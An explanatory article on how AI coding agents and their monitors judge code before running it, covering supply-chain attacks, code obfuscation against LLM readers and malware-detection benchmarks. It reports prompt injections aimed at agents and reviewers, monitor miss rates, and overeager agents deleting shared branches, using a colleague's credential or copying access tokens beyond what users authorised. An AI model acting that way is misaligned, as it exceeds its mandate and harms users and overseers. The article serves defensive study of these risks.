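# Judging the intent of code an AI agent is about to run

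## What an agent has to judge before it runs code

An AI coding agent is a program that lets a large language model do software work on a computer. The model reads files, edits them, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. An agent usually runs with the permissions of the person who started it, so its commands can read that person's passwords, delete their files or send their work to someone else's machine.

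Judging the intent of code means working out, before it runs, whether running it would serve the user. Developers of virus scanners and software registry operators have dealt with a related question about programs for decades. An agent must also consider the conversation, because a command that one user asked for may be a serious breach for another. The agent often has to make this judgment about code that somebody else wrote.

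### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, and other coding agents work in much the same way. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model the user's request along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. The cycle from the user's request to that message is one turn, which can contain hundreds of commands.

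According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user types "fix the failing tests", Claude Code is likely to run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The first and last steps execute code from the project, and the agent takes the first before it has opened any source file.

A command the model proposes usually needs approval before it runs. The harness may ask the user or a monitor, which is a separate model call that approves or blocks what the acting agent (the model carrying out the task) proposes. The user may also have switched approval off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that a monitor would replace the user as the default approver on several of the company's plans, partly because users were approving 97% of the prompts they saw.

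Planted attacks succeed more often when commands run without being judged first. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agent products, all using the same underlying model, on 23 coding tasks with hostile material planted in the surroundings. The attack succeeded in 95.6% of runs with automatic approval on and 29.2% with it off. The agents also completed more of their legitimate work with automatic approval on, so part of the gap is probably due to more commands of every kind going through.

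The text of a command can reveal little about the code it runs. A two-word command to run the tests may execute thousands of lines across dozens of files. In Claude Code's auto mode, the monitor doesn't review ordinary edits inside the project folder, so a script the agent writes there is checked only when the agent tries to run it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* therefore sets a rule that the monitor should evaluate the contents of any file the agent wrote and is about to run.

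### Where the code comes from

That rule works for code the agent has just written, because the session record contains the text. There is less to read when code reaches the agent in other ways.

- The acting agent writes code itself, from one-line commands to whole programs.
- The repository, meaning the project folder with its history, contains tests, build scripts and configuration files that run as part of normal work. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted hostile code in copies of 20 real repositories. In half of their test cases the code sat in the test or configuration file that the task would touch. In the other half that file only called a script stored deeper in the project, so an agent that read the obvious file would see little.
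- A package is reusable code that a developer installs from a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Packages depend on other packages, and one installation can bring in many that the user has never heard of.
- A skill is a bundle of written instructions, often with scripts, that extends what an agent can do. It supplies code and also tells the agent when to run it.
- An address on the web can supply a script that the agent downloads and runs in one step.

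According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's monitor judges code partly by how it arrives. By default, it blocks commands that download code and execute it directly, but allows the installation of packages that the project's own files already list. Both kinds of code come from third-party servers, but somebody on the project chose the listed package, and the rule treats that choice as evidence that the package is safe.

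### Three questions inside "intent"

To judge intent, an agent has to answer at least three questions: what the code will do, what its author meant it to do, and whether this user authorised that effect. The effects depend on the code and the machine it runs on. The agent has to infer the author's purpose from the code and whatever is known of its origin. Authorisation depends on what the user has said.

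For example, a developer might push new work with Git, the standard tool for keeping a software project's history. A push copies the work from one machine to a remote, which is a copy of the repository held elsewhere, often on a hosting site such as GitHub. Developers do this many times a day.

A git push command contains an operation and usually a nickname for the remote repository. The local repository's configuration gives the address behind the nickname, and the commits contain the material to be sent, but neither shows who owns the destination or who can read it. A routine push of a company's code to the team's private repository would be a leak if the repository were public, so Anthropic now has its monitor check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs. A push can also have delayed effects. For example, a change to the instructions for an automated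 build server may cause that server to send out secrets hours later, and Claude Code's default rules block such a change at the commit or push, whether or not the build starts then.

The author's intent can be hard to judge from the code. Suppose a release script in the repository ends with a git push. A colleague may have written that line to save time, or an intruder may have altered the script to send the work to their own server. The line could read the same in both cases. Claude Code's rules avoid having to judge motive by checking when the remote was configured. Remotes that the project already had when the session started count as trusted, and remotes that someone added or redirected during the session do not. This is easy to check, but it depends on the user's initial configuration being sound.

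An agent has to judge whether the user authorised what the code will do. "Push this branch" authorises an ordinary push, but vaguer requests can leave the user's permission unclear. In Anthropic's guide to configuring the monitor, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on the remote, but "force-push this branch" does. A user who has written "don't push" has withdrawn permission even for pushes that the default rules would allow.

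A small change to the example separates authorisation completely from the other two questions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had another model continue each one in the role of the user. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to push its work and propose it for merging. The remote rejects the agent's credential, but a nearby file contains a valid one belonging to a named colleague. If the agent uses it, the push does exactly what the user wanted and no attacker is involved, but nobody authorised the agent to act under the colleague's name. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each took the credential in between 1 and 6 of the 100 sessions.

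The author's purpose doesn't matter when a command's effect is visible in the command itself. A command that would send a file of passwords to an unknown server is wrong whatever prompted it. Anthropic relies on this argument when it hides the contents of files and web pages from its monitor. The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, which Anthropic considers nearly always enough. When the effect isn't visible in the command, the judge has to consider who wrote the code and why.

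### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to reach it, but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel lines of work in a repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared remote, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Such actions are hard to catch because they don't look hostile. More than one company's models do this. In one trial from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of harmless tasks, four different agents received the same tidy-up request, and three of them destroyed an old settings file that they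 should have left alone. Lim and Neo cite a report from OpenAI that its GPT-5.6 Sol model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive.

In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about the effects of its code. It may think that a database is a test copy when other people depend on it, or that a branch is its own when it isn't. Honest mistakes can be hard to distinguish from overeagerness. In another case in the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it without knowing whose it was.

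In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a code comment, to redirect it from the user's task. The agent may then write the harmful command itself, so checking who wrote the code would identify the agent even though the code serves the attacker's purpose.

A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. At the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it. The possibility undermines self-assessment, in which the agent judges code it wrote or is about to run, because the agent's own review will not stop it if the harmful effect serves its goal.

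The reason hardly matters to a monitor, and Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases. It matters much more to anyone trying to improve an agent's judgement, because better knowledge of the machine would prevent many honest mistakes but would not stop an overeager agent that already knew what it was deleting.

### An honest agent and a hostile author

All four reasons concern faults in the agent's conduct or in what has influenced the agent. They do not explicitly cover the case where the agent acts sensibly for the right user but the code it runs is hostile. The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 is a clear example.

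LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a common way to call language models from many companies. It is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). On 24 March an attacker published two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attacker probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the project used in its release process and that had itself been compromised. The added code searched the machine for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the affected part of the package, while the code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, so installing the package was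 enough.

Agents were among those that installed the altered version of LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recounts how the company that first reported the attack found it. A plugin running inside the code editor Cursor depended on LiteLLM and pulled in the new version, though nobody had asked for it by name. The company noticed because a bug made the malware start so many copies of itself that the machine crashed. SentinelOne, a security firm, describes a customer whose Claude Code session, running with permission checks switched off, updated LiteLLM to the altered version during ordinary work. The firm's software detected the resulting process by its behaviour and killed it. SentinelOne tells the story to advertise that software, but the route it describes fits the other accounts.

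PyPI counts more than 119,000 downloads of the altered versions and reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. LiteLLM puts that time at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is safer to use because PyPI runs the registry and breaks the time down into 79 minutes to the first report and 72 more to the quarantine. PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest.

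The three questions have these answers for that installation: the user had authorised LiteLLM, or at least something that needed it; the effect was theft, although the same command had been harmless the day before; and the genuine maintainers had written nearly all of the code, but a thief had written the rest. The agent was wrong about what the installation would do, but this fits Anthropic's definition of "honest mistake" only loosely, because the definition concerns an agent that misreads how far its own action reaches. Closer attention to the user's systems would not have helped. A monitor that saw only the conversation and the command would also have had little reason to flag the installation. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names that imitate well-known ones, so the name can be a warning sign, but LiteLLM's name and reputation were real. FutureSearch found that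 LiteLLM's public repository contained no release matching version 1.82.8, but an agent would have had to look for that discrepancy.

### What researchers count as bad

The three questions have different answers, so what a test of "judging code" measures depends on which question its labels answer. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) label a package as malicious if someone deliberately put harmful functions into it, which is a label about the author. Zhu and colleagues label the effect in *Beyond the Payload*, counting an attack as successful when a planted secret leaves the machine. Lim and Neo ask whether the agent exceeded the user's mandate.

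The same event can pass one test and fail another. A push made with a colleague's credential contains no malicious code, but it is a clear violation under Lim and Neo's test. An agent that runs a poisoned test suite because the user asked for the tests has stayed within its mandate, even though running the suite leaked a secret. A malicious package that nobody runs has no effect, but it is still malicious under Ryan and colleagues' test.

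The choice of label can change a monitor's score considerably. Anthropic tested one version of its monitor on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the user's environment and on 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions. The monitor missed 5.7% of the artificial attempts and 17% of the overeager actions, though the 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 cases. Anthropic found that when the monitor missed an overeager action, it had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether something the user said amounted to consent. The two rates measure performance on different tasks, so their average would not describe performance on either task. Averaging scores from different research groups calls for even more caution, because the groups also use different code and different models.

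### How the scores work

Most of the measures are calculated from four counts. The verdicts in this table are invented to show the arithmetic on a sample of 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages, the same numbers that Ryan and colleagues sampled for one of their experiments.

| | Judge flags it | Judge lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 84 | 93 |

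The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the judge lets through, here 1 in 10, or 10%. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches, here 90%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 9 in 93, or just under 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 9 in 18, or 50%. Half of the judge's alarms are therefore false, even though it classifies about nine in ten items correctly.

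F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.64 in the example. It is low if either precision or recall is low, so a judge cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on how rare the harmful items are. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI holds about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one, but their sample has about nine. If the judge in the table kept the same miss rate and false alarm rate at 73 to 1, its precision would fall from 50% to about 11%, and its F1 to about 0.20. Harmful commands are probably even rarer among those an agent ordinarily runs, so even a small false alarm rate would cause many interruptions for each harmful command caught.

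Some judges return a score instead of a verdict, and the user chooses the threshold score that triggers a flag. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a judge's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the judge gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sample above allows 930 such pairs, so a judge that ordered 837 of them correctly would have an AUROC of 0.9. Even when AUROC is high, there may be no threshold at which the miss rate and the false alarm rate are both tolerable.

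Experiments with working agents need two further measures. The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the planted harmful effect occurred. In *Beyond the Payload*, this means that a fake server inside the test environment received a message containing the planted secret. The alert rate is the share of runs in which the agent flagged the code, warned the user or refused to continue. That study used another language model to identify these runs from the transcripts. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a run counts towards both if the agent warns the user after sending the secret, and towards neither if the agent never reaches the poisoned file. A low attack success rate alone is therefore weak evidence of good judgement. Zhu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more than five times as often when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when the user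 asked it to fix a bug, and they attribute the difference largely to how often the agent executed the poisoned file.

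## How code can hide its purpose from a model that reads it

Even if an agent reads a file before running it, the file's author may have deliberately made it hard to work out what the file does. Obfuscation makes code harder to read without changing what it does. Camouflage makes harmful code look ordinary through its names, comments or place in a project. Both interfere with the evidence a language model uses when it reads code.

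### What a model works from

A language model reads code as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. It doesn't run the program, so it has to predict from the text what the program would do. The names of functions and variables suggest what each part is for, and comments explain it in ordinary language. The model can recognise common routines, such as login checks and sorting, because its training data included many examples. It can also follow the flow of data, meaning where a value comes from, what changes it and where it ends up.

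A program's behaviour depends on its data flow and the order in which its steps run. Names, comments and familiar patterns usually match that behaviour, so they make good shortcuts for understanding it, but an author can change a name or a comment without changing what the program does.

*Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) gives a simple example of the shortcut. A short Java program uses a function named binomialCoefficient to calculate how many ways there are to choose two items from three. A model that read it recalled the formula and gave the right answer, 3, with little reference to the individual lines. The researchers then gave the function a meaningless name and added conditions and statements that did not affect the result. The model answered 3 again, but it worked through the conditions and arithmetic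 step by step, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

Over many programs, some of those steps go wrong. Rong and colleagues asked four small open models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families yes-or-no questions about how Java programs behave, before and after obfuscating the programs. They ran every altered program to confirm that it still behaved the same. Every model's accuracy fell by 6 to 12 percentage points on both sets of programs. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-14B, went from 94.6% to 85.3% on one set. The weakest fell to 64%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

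The researchers restored much of the lost accuracy without retraining the models. They used conventional program analysis to find the statements that could affect the answer, then made the models give those statements more weight as they read. The models could apparently already use the evidence, but the clutter and the missing names had kept them from giving it enough weight.

Names matter even more when the question is what a program is for. *When Names Disappear* (2025) treats names and structure as two separate channels of meaning, and reports that removing the names makes a model much worse at summarizing a program's purpose. Part of that loss would affect any reader, because programs with different purposes can have nearly identical structure. A backup tool and a data thief's program, for example, may both collect, compress and upload files. A reader tells them apart by the names, the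 comments and the upload destination.

False names can impair a model's understanding of code more than missing ones because they suggest a wrong answer. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) changed identifiers (the names a programmer chooses for functions and variables) without changing the code's structure. Models generally performed worse as the names became less informative. When the names were misleading, the models' answers often moved towards the meaning the names suggested. Neither rewording the prompt nor fine-tuning the models (training them further on examples of the task) removed the pattern.

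### The published families

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, sort obfuscation by whether it changes the layout of the code, the flow of data or the flow of control, which is the order in which steps run. Camouflage and attacks on the model itself fall partly outside that scheme. The main families in the published work are these:

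- Renamed identifiers: the author replaces meaningful names with meaningless ones, which removes the quickest clue to what each part is for.
- Encoded or encrypted text: web addresses, commands and other strings appear in scrambled form until the program restores them. A reader who looks for a suspicious address in the file won't see one.
- Compiler-level changes to control flow: a compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and it can also rearrange the steps or add branches that never run. The familiar patterns disappear although the results stay the same.
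- Sheer length: the harmful lines are a tiny part of a large body of code. A model can read only so much at once, and reading everything costs time and money.
- Behaviour spread over several files: each file looks harmless alone, and the purpose appears only when a reader follows the calls between them. In one campaign that the security firm Koi Security investigated, the package itself looked clean and the harmful part came from a server that the attacker controlled.
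- Innocent names and comments: the code presents itself as something routine, such as a test helper or an extension of a well-known tool.
- Text addressed to the model: the file contains a sentence that plays no part in the program and exists to influence a language model that reviews it. This is a prompt injection aimed at the reviewer.

Li and colleagues excluded files longer than 500 lines to stay within what their models could handle. Such limits make a test manageable, but published results therefore provide little evidence about whether models can detect a harmful passage deep inside a very large file.

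A package called eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 shows two of these families in real use. A user uploaded it to npm in February 2024, and it had reached 18,988 downloads by December 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). Its name imitates an extension of a popular plugin for ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for errors. Inside the package, Koi Security found a sentence that no part of the program used, containing an instruction to forget everything the reader knew and a claim that the code was legitimate and tested. Koi's scanner flagged the package because of this attempt to reassure a reviewer. The discovery doesn't establish whether the sentence ever changed another scanner's verdict.

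### What obfuscation does to a model's verdict

Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 functions written in C. They translated the functions into LLVM intermediate representation, a readable form partway between source code and machine code, and used a public tool to make obfuscated versions. They had each model judge each version three times in separate chats and took the majority verdict.

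Half of the 40 functions are labelled "vulnerable" and half "secure". None is labelled "malicious", although the paper's full title refers to malware detection. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and it is usually an honest mistake. The prompt asked about signs of malicious behaviour as well as vulnerabilities, but the labels could only be used to score the answers about vulnerabilities. The results therefore show how obfuscation affects a model's judgement of code, but not how often a model misses malware.

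| Model | Secure functions flagged, before | Secure functions flagged, after | Vulnerable functions missed, before | Vulnerable functions missed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Across the three models, obfuscation doubled the false alarms, from 21 of 60 verdicts on secure functions to 42. Missed vulnerabilities fell from 14 of 60 to 10. Böke and Torka write that obfuscation led the models to pass vulnerable functions as harmless, but their results contradict this for two of the three models, and the third, ChatGPT-4o, missed only one more function than before. The increase in false alarms would be easy to miss from F1 scores alone. Claude Sonnet 4's F1 rose slightly after obfuscation, from 0.67 to 0.69, even though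 the model then flagged 14 of the 20 secure functions.

Some of this suspicion may have come from the prompt for the obfuscated versions, which described the code as obfuscated. The models also received the original C source before the translated forms, and an agent that encounters obfuscated code would not normally have that source. Each group had only 20 functions, so one changed verdict moves a rate by five percentage points.

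Li and colleagues ran a much larger test of the same kind. They took 565 files in C, C++, Python and Solidity (a language for blockchain programs), each with a known vulnerability. GPT-4o rewrote the files using 19 obfuscation techniques, and the researchers checked and corrected the results by hand. They then tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini, along with 12 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. A detection counted only if the model named the right type of vulnerability.

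Obfuscation hardly changed the total number of detections, because the models missed some vulnerabilities they had found before but found others they had missed. On the Solidity files, they lost a detection in 10.7% of comparisons and gained one in 8.1%. On the Python files, the figures were 7.5% and 6.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation sometimes removes a misleading cue, which would fit the evidence about names. Some of these changes are probably noise, since any rewriting of a borderline file can change a model's answer.

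Scores on three of the four languages also had little room to fall. Before any obfuscation, none of the 15 models named the right flaw in more than 29% of the C, C++ or Python files, while the best model on Solidity, o3-mini, did so in 89%. A stable total in C, C++ and Python mostly reflects how hard the task already was, so it isn't good evidence that obfuscation is harmless.

Li and colleagues also scored the same answers more generously, counting any report of a vulnerability as a success even if it named the wrong flaw. Success rates rose, and for most models they were higher on the obfuscated code than on the original. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters went from 39% to 80% on the C files after the researchers replaced the names. These higher scores are weak evidence of better detection, because every file in the test contained a flaw and a model that flagged everything would have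 scored 100%. Böke and Torka included secure functions in their test, and false alarms doubled after obfuscation. The likelier explanation for both results is that obfuscated code makes these models more suspicious in general without making them better at finding what is wrong.

The study also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and Codex running GPT-5-Codex. On most of the test files, the agents named the right flaw more often than the models did, both before and after obfuscation. On the files where obfuscation had most reduced the other models' detections, it rarely made the agents miss a flaw they had detected before. However, the researchers had picked those files because the other models did badly on them, so the comparison favours the agents.

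Results about vulnerabilities only partly apply to malicious code. A function may be vulnerable because it fails to check the length of its input, whereas malicious code has to do something, such as read a password file or contact a server, and that action may remain visible even when the code around it is unreadable. Tests of package classifiers on obfuscated malware are closer to the problem an agent faces when judging code it is about to run.

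### Recovering a hidden value

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador, 2026) tested whether models could find an address in altered code, a narrower task than judging whether the code is malicious. An IoC, or indicator of compromise, is a trace, such as an internet address, that connects a program to an attacker. The researchers placed an address in each of 336 harmless JavaScript programs and made 12 altered versions of every program. They then asked five models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Command-R7B) whether each file contained an address and, if so, what it was.

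All five models found the address when it was in plain text. Four still reported one in essentially every file after the researchers had encoded it in Base64 (a standard way to write data as letters and digits), renamed the identifiers, added unused code or restructured the program. Command-R7B, a much smaller model from Cohere, did worse and failed completely on the restructured files. When the researchers encrypted the address, detection fell almost to zero for every model, although each file contained the key and the decryption routine.

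The models therefore had everything they needed to recover the address. Base64 is common enough that a model can often decode a short string from its training, but decryption takes a long series of exact calculations. The prompt required a brief answer in a fixed format, which left no room to write out the steps, and the models could not run any code. The failure shows the limits of reading code in one pass. An agent with a sandbox, which limits what running code can reach, might be able to run the decryption routine there and read the result.

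The models seldom indicated uncertainty when they failed. GPT-4 Turbo did not report an address in about 2,680 of its 4,362 answers. It answered "don't know" in only 37 of those and "no" in nearly all the rest. "Don't know" would be more useful to an agent about to run a file, because it gives the agent a reason to look further. About 12% of the addresses that Gemini 1.5 Pro reported were wrong. One address, from a range reserved for private networks, accounted for 206 of the wrong answers in the study, and Morales and colleagues interpret it as a default guess.

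A model may be able to judge intent without knowing the address. A program that is supposed to sort numbers but also decrypts a hidden string is odd, whatever the string contains. A model could flag the program for concealing something, even if it can't decrypt the string.

### Noticing obfuscation and reading through it

Noticing obfuscation was the easier task, at least for the best model in Ferrari, Alecci and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps*. The researchers asked only whether an app's code was obfuscated, not whether the app was malicious. They made ten obfuscated copies of each of ten open-source apps. They showed the models a sample of each app's classes, the units into which Android code is divided, and counted the app as obfuscated if the models flagged more than a set share of the sample. The six models were gpt-5-mini,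 gpt-4o-mini and four open ones: DeepSeek-R1 32B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 30B.

With the most detailed prompt and a threshold of 10%, gpt-5-mini flagged every obfuscated copy and none of the ten originals. This score is flattering because the researchers chose the prompt and threshold using the same apps, and the prompt described the nine individual transformations they had applied. Ten clean apps are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Other models did much worse. DeepSeek-R1 32B flagged almost every app, clean or obfuscated, at most thresholds. Conventional tools did worse still. Two of the four compared found none of the obfuscated apps, and the only one designed specifically to detect obfuscation flagged 90% of the clean ones.

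A test on apps from Google Play gives a better idea of how well gpt-5-mini notices obfuscation. The researchers ran it on 1,000 randomly chosen apps with the settings they had already fixed. Two of the researchers then examined 88 of the apps by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. Judged against their labels, the model caught 96% of the obfuscated apps (its recall), and 82% of the apps it flagged were obfuscated (its precision). In the earlier test on ten open-source apps, the procedure took almost five minutes per app on average, which would be a long delay if an agent had to wait for it before every command.

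Ferrari and colleagues also asked the models to name the technique used in code that was already known to be obfuscated, and gpt-5-mini's first choice was right 84% of the time. Naming the technique only identifies how the code is hidden. A model can correctly report that strings are encrypted without knowing what they contain, and the models that Morales and colleagues tested could not work out the contents even when the key was in the file.

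Making obfuscated code easier to read may not recover its meaning. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) examines compiled malware to which the developers had added their own obfuscation. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, simplified the code and made it more readable, but reliably recovering what the programs computed required a model fine-tuned for that task. Simplified code can help a human analyst, but it could mislead an agent if the simplification changed what the code does.

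All of these measurements lag behind current AI. The four studies of obfuscation, by Böke and Torka, Li and colleagues, Morales and colleagues, and Ferrari and colleagues, tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that newer versions have replaced some of the models they tested, and Ferrari and colleagues say GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 might do better but cost too much to test. Newer models are much better at programming, so they may well understand more obfuscated code than these figures suggest. The figures for encrypted text are the most likely to be out of date, because they come from the oldest models, working without tools or room to reason.

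Even a model that was better at noticing obfuscation could not judge intent from that alone, because honest developers obfuscate their code too. Companies do it to protect their methods from competitors. On Android, R8, the default tool for making apps smaller, also replaces meaningful names with short meaningless ones. Web developers routinely bundle many files into one, remove the spacing and shorten long names so that pages load faster. The result can be as hard to read as deliberately obfuscated code.

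In the Google Play sample, the model flagged 72% of the 1,000 apps as obfuscated. If the error rates from the hand-checked apps hold for the rest, about 600 of the 1,000 really were. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 apps were malicious and all 10 used obfuscation, as did 60% of the harmless ones. A judge that blocked every obfuscated app would stop all 10 malicious apps but also 594 harmless ones, so less than 2% of the apps it blocked would be malicious.

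Obfuscation is more informative about intent where it is unusual. It is routine in the released version of a commercial app, but much harder to explain in the test folder of an open-source project, whose developers want other people to read and change the code. An agent that finds an unreadable file there can look for the readable original, ask the user about the file, or leave it alone. Bundled web code normally has a readable original, and if the project contains it, the agent can rebuild the bundle and compare the result with the file it found.

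A harmful function can be camouflaged with a sensible name and a plausible comment. It then contains none of the meaningless names that helped gpt-5-mini recognise obfuscated apps, and the misleading name may lead the model to interpret the function as harmless, as it did in the tests by Shen and colleagues. To catch it, the agent has to follow what the code does with the user's data and compare that with the name and comment.

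## How well models tell malicious software from harmless software

Malware detection mainly involves comparing what code does with what it claims to do. Researchers have tested how well models do this on thousands of malicious packages. In most of these tests, the model only has to judge the code, whereas an agent also has to finish a user's task.

### Verdicts on small packages

Ryan and colleagues collected 370 malicious packages and 3,700 harmless ones from PyPI and gave 13 models two tasks. The first was to read a file and decide whether its package was malicious, and the second was to name the harmful behaviours in a package. Twelve were open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, and the thirteenth was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers tried five styles of prompt and three temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is).

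Averaged over these settings, F1 on the yes-or-no task ranged from 0.40 for Gemma-3-4B to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. The models seldom missed malicious packages, with recall below 0.5 in only 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and temperature. The main problem was false alarms, with precision below 0.5 in 51% of the combinations.

The models had a mean F1 of 0.74 when given a plain request without examples. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which often helps language models, lowered the mean to 0.23, and 11 of the 13 models then scored between 0.14 and 0.22. Flagging every package in the sample would have scored 0.18, so these 11 models were hardly distinguishing malicious packages from harmless ones. One model, Qwen-3 Coder, went from an F1 of 0 to 1.0 when only the temperature changed.

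The averages may be lower than what a developer would get in practice, because a developer would pick a setting that works. At their best settings, nine of the models scored above 0.90, including four with perfect scores. But those scores are too high, because the researchers chose the best settings using the same packages they used for scoring.

The researchers also used only 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages, to save computing time. A perfect score on so small a sample doesn't rule out a judge that misses malicious packages or raises false alarms. A judge that misses a quarter of all malicious packages would still catch all 10 about 6% of the time, and one with a 3% false alarm rate would clear all 93 harmless ones about as often.

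The harmless packages were unusually short, too. Ryan and colleagues started with 9,127 candidates, dropped those under 20 lines and kept the 3,700 shortest, all 260 lines or shorter. The median candidate had 288 lines, so more than half were longer than any package in the test. They wanted the harmless packages to resemble the malicious ones, whose median length was 36 lines, and to fit within the models' limits. This choice excluded the longest packages, which contain the most harmless code that a model could mistake for malicious code.

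GPT-4.1 did worse in a larger test. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 4,757 PyPI packages, with the harmless ones taken from the most downloaded, which tend to be more complex. The model caught more than 98% of the malicious packages but also flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. On a set of newer packages, chosen to postdate its training data, it caught only 79% of the malicious ones. Familiarity with older, published malware may have helped it on the first set.

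GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and neither study tested any of the strongest current models. Those models would probably do better, particularly on long packages, but neither study can show by how much.

### Naming what makes a package malicious

A verdict is easier to check when it comes with a reason. In their second task, Ryan and colleagues asked models to identify features that suggest malice, called indicators, in each of the 370 malicious packages. Examples include a hidden command or a name that imitates a popular package. They used a list of 47 indicators in seven categories, and a typical package contained eight or nine.

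The models' average F1, with common labels weighted more heavily, was 0.69 for identifying the category of behaviour and 0.48 for identifying the specific indicator. The models found 41% of the indicators that were present. At least one indicator was right in 92% of the answers, but only 135 of 50,892 answers gave exactly the right set.

The models missed some malicious techniques far more often than others. They missed 29% of shell commands and 34% of cases of hidden code execution, both of which leave recognisable text in the file. They missed 81% of cases of error suppression (code that hides failures from the user), 88% of decoy functions (working features that serve as cover) and 97% of cases of combosquatting (naming a package by adding a word to a well-known name).

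Ryan and colleagues attribute the difference to where the evidence is found. Recognising an imitated name requires knowing which packages are popular, and recognising a suspicious author requires that author's history. Error suppression is visible in the file, but careless programmers silence errors too, so it counts against a package only if the author meant to hide something. A decoy is harder still to recognise, because it does what the documentation describes and nothing in its own code shows whether it is a real feature or a cover for something malicious.

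With familiar code, the models reported behavior that was absent. They did this in 12,109 cases for code that runs during installation and in 10,554 for code that downloads and launches a harmful payload. An ordinary web request or a standard installation script was often enough to trigger a false report. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the models match keywords without following the data or understanding the program's purpose.

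That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. To establish it, the researchers would have had to keep the keywords and change the code around them. Some of the recorded errors are disputes about labels. In one package, the label marked attack code that the author had disabled, while the model correctly reported the command that would run. In another, the label was combosquatting and the model answered typosquatting, the closely related trick of misspelling a known name. The models also missed 97% of cases where a program loads a module dynamically, although that is visible in the code and has little to do with the author's intent.

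The explanation is more convincing for names and authors, because the models couldn't see download figures or account histories. An agent with web access could look these up before installing a package, and Ryan and colleagues recommend pairing models with such checks.

### How rare malware changes the results

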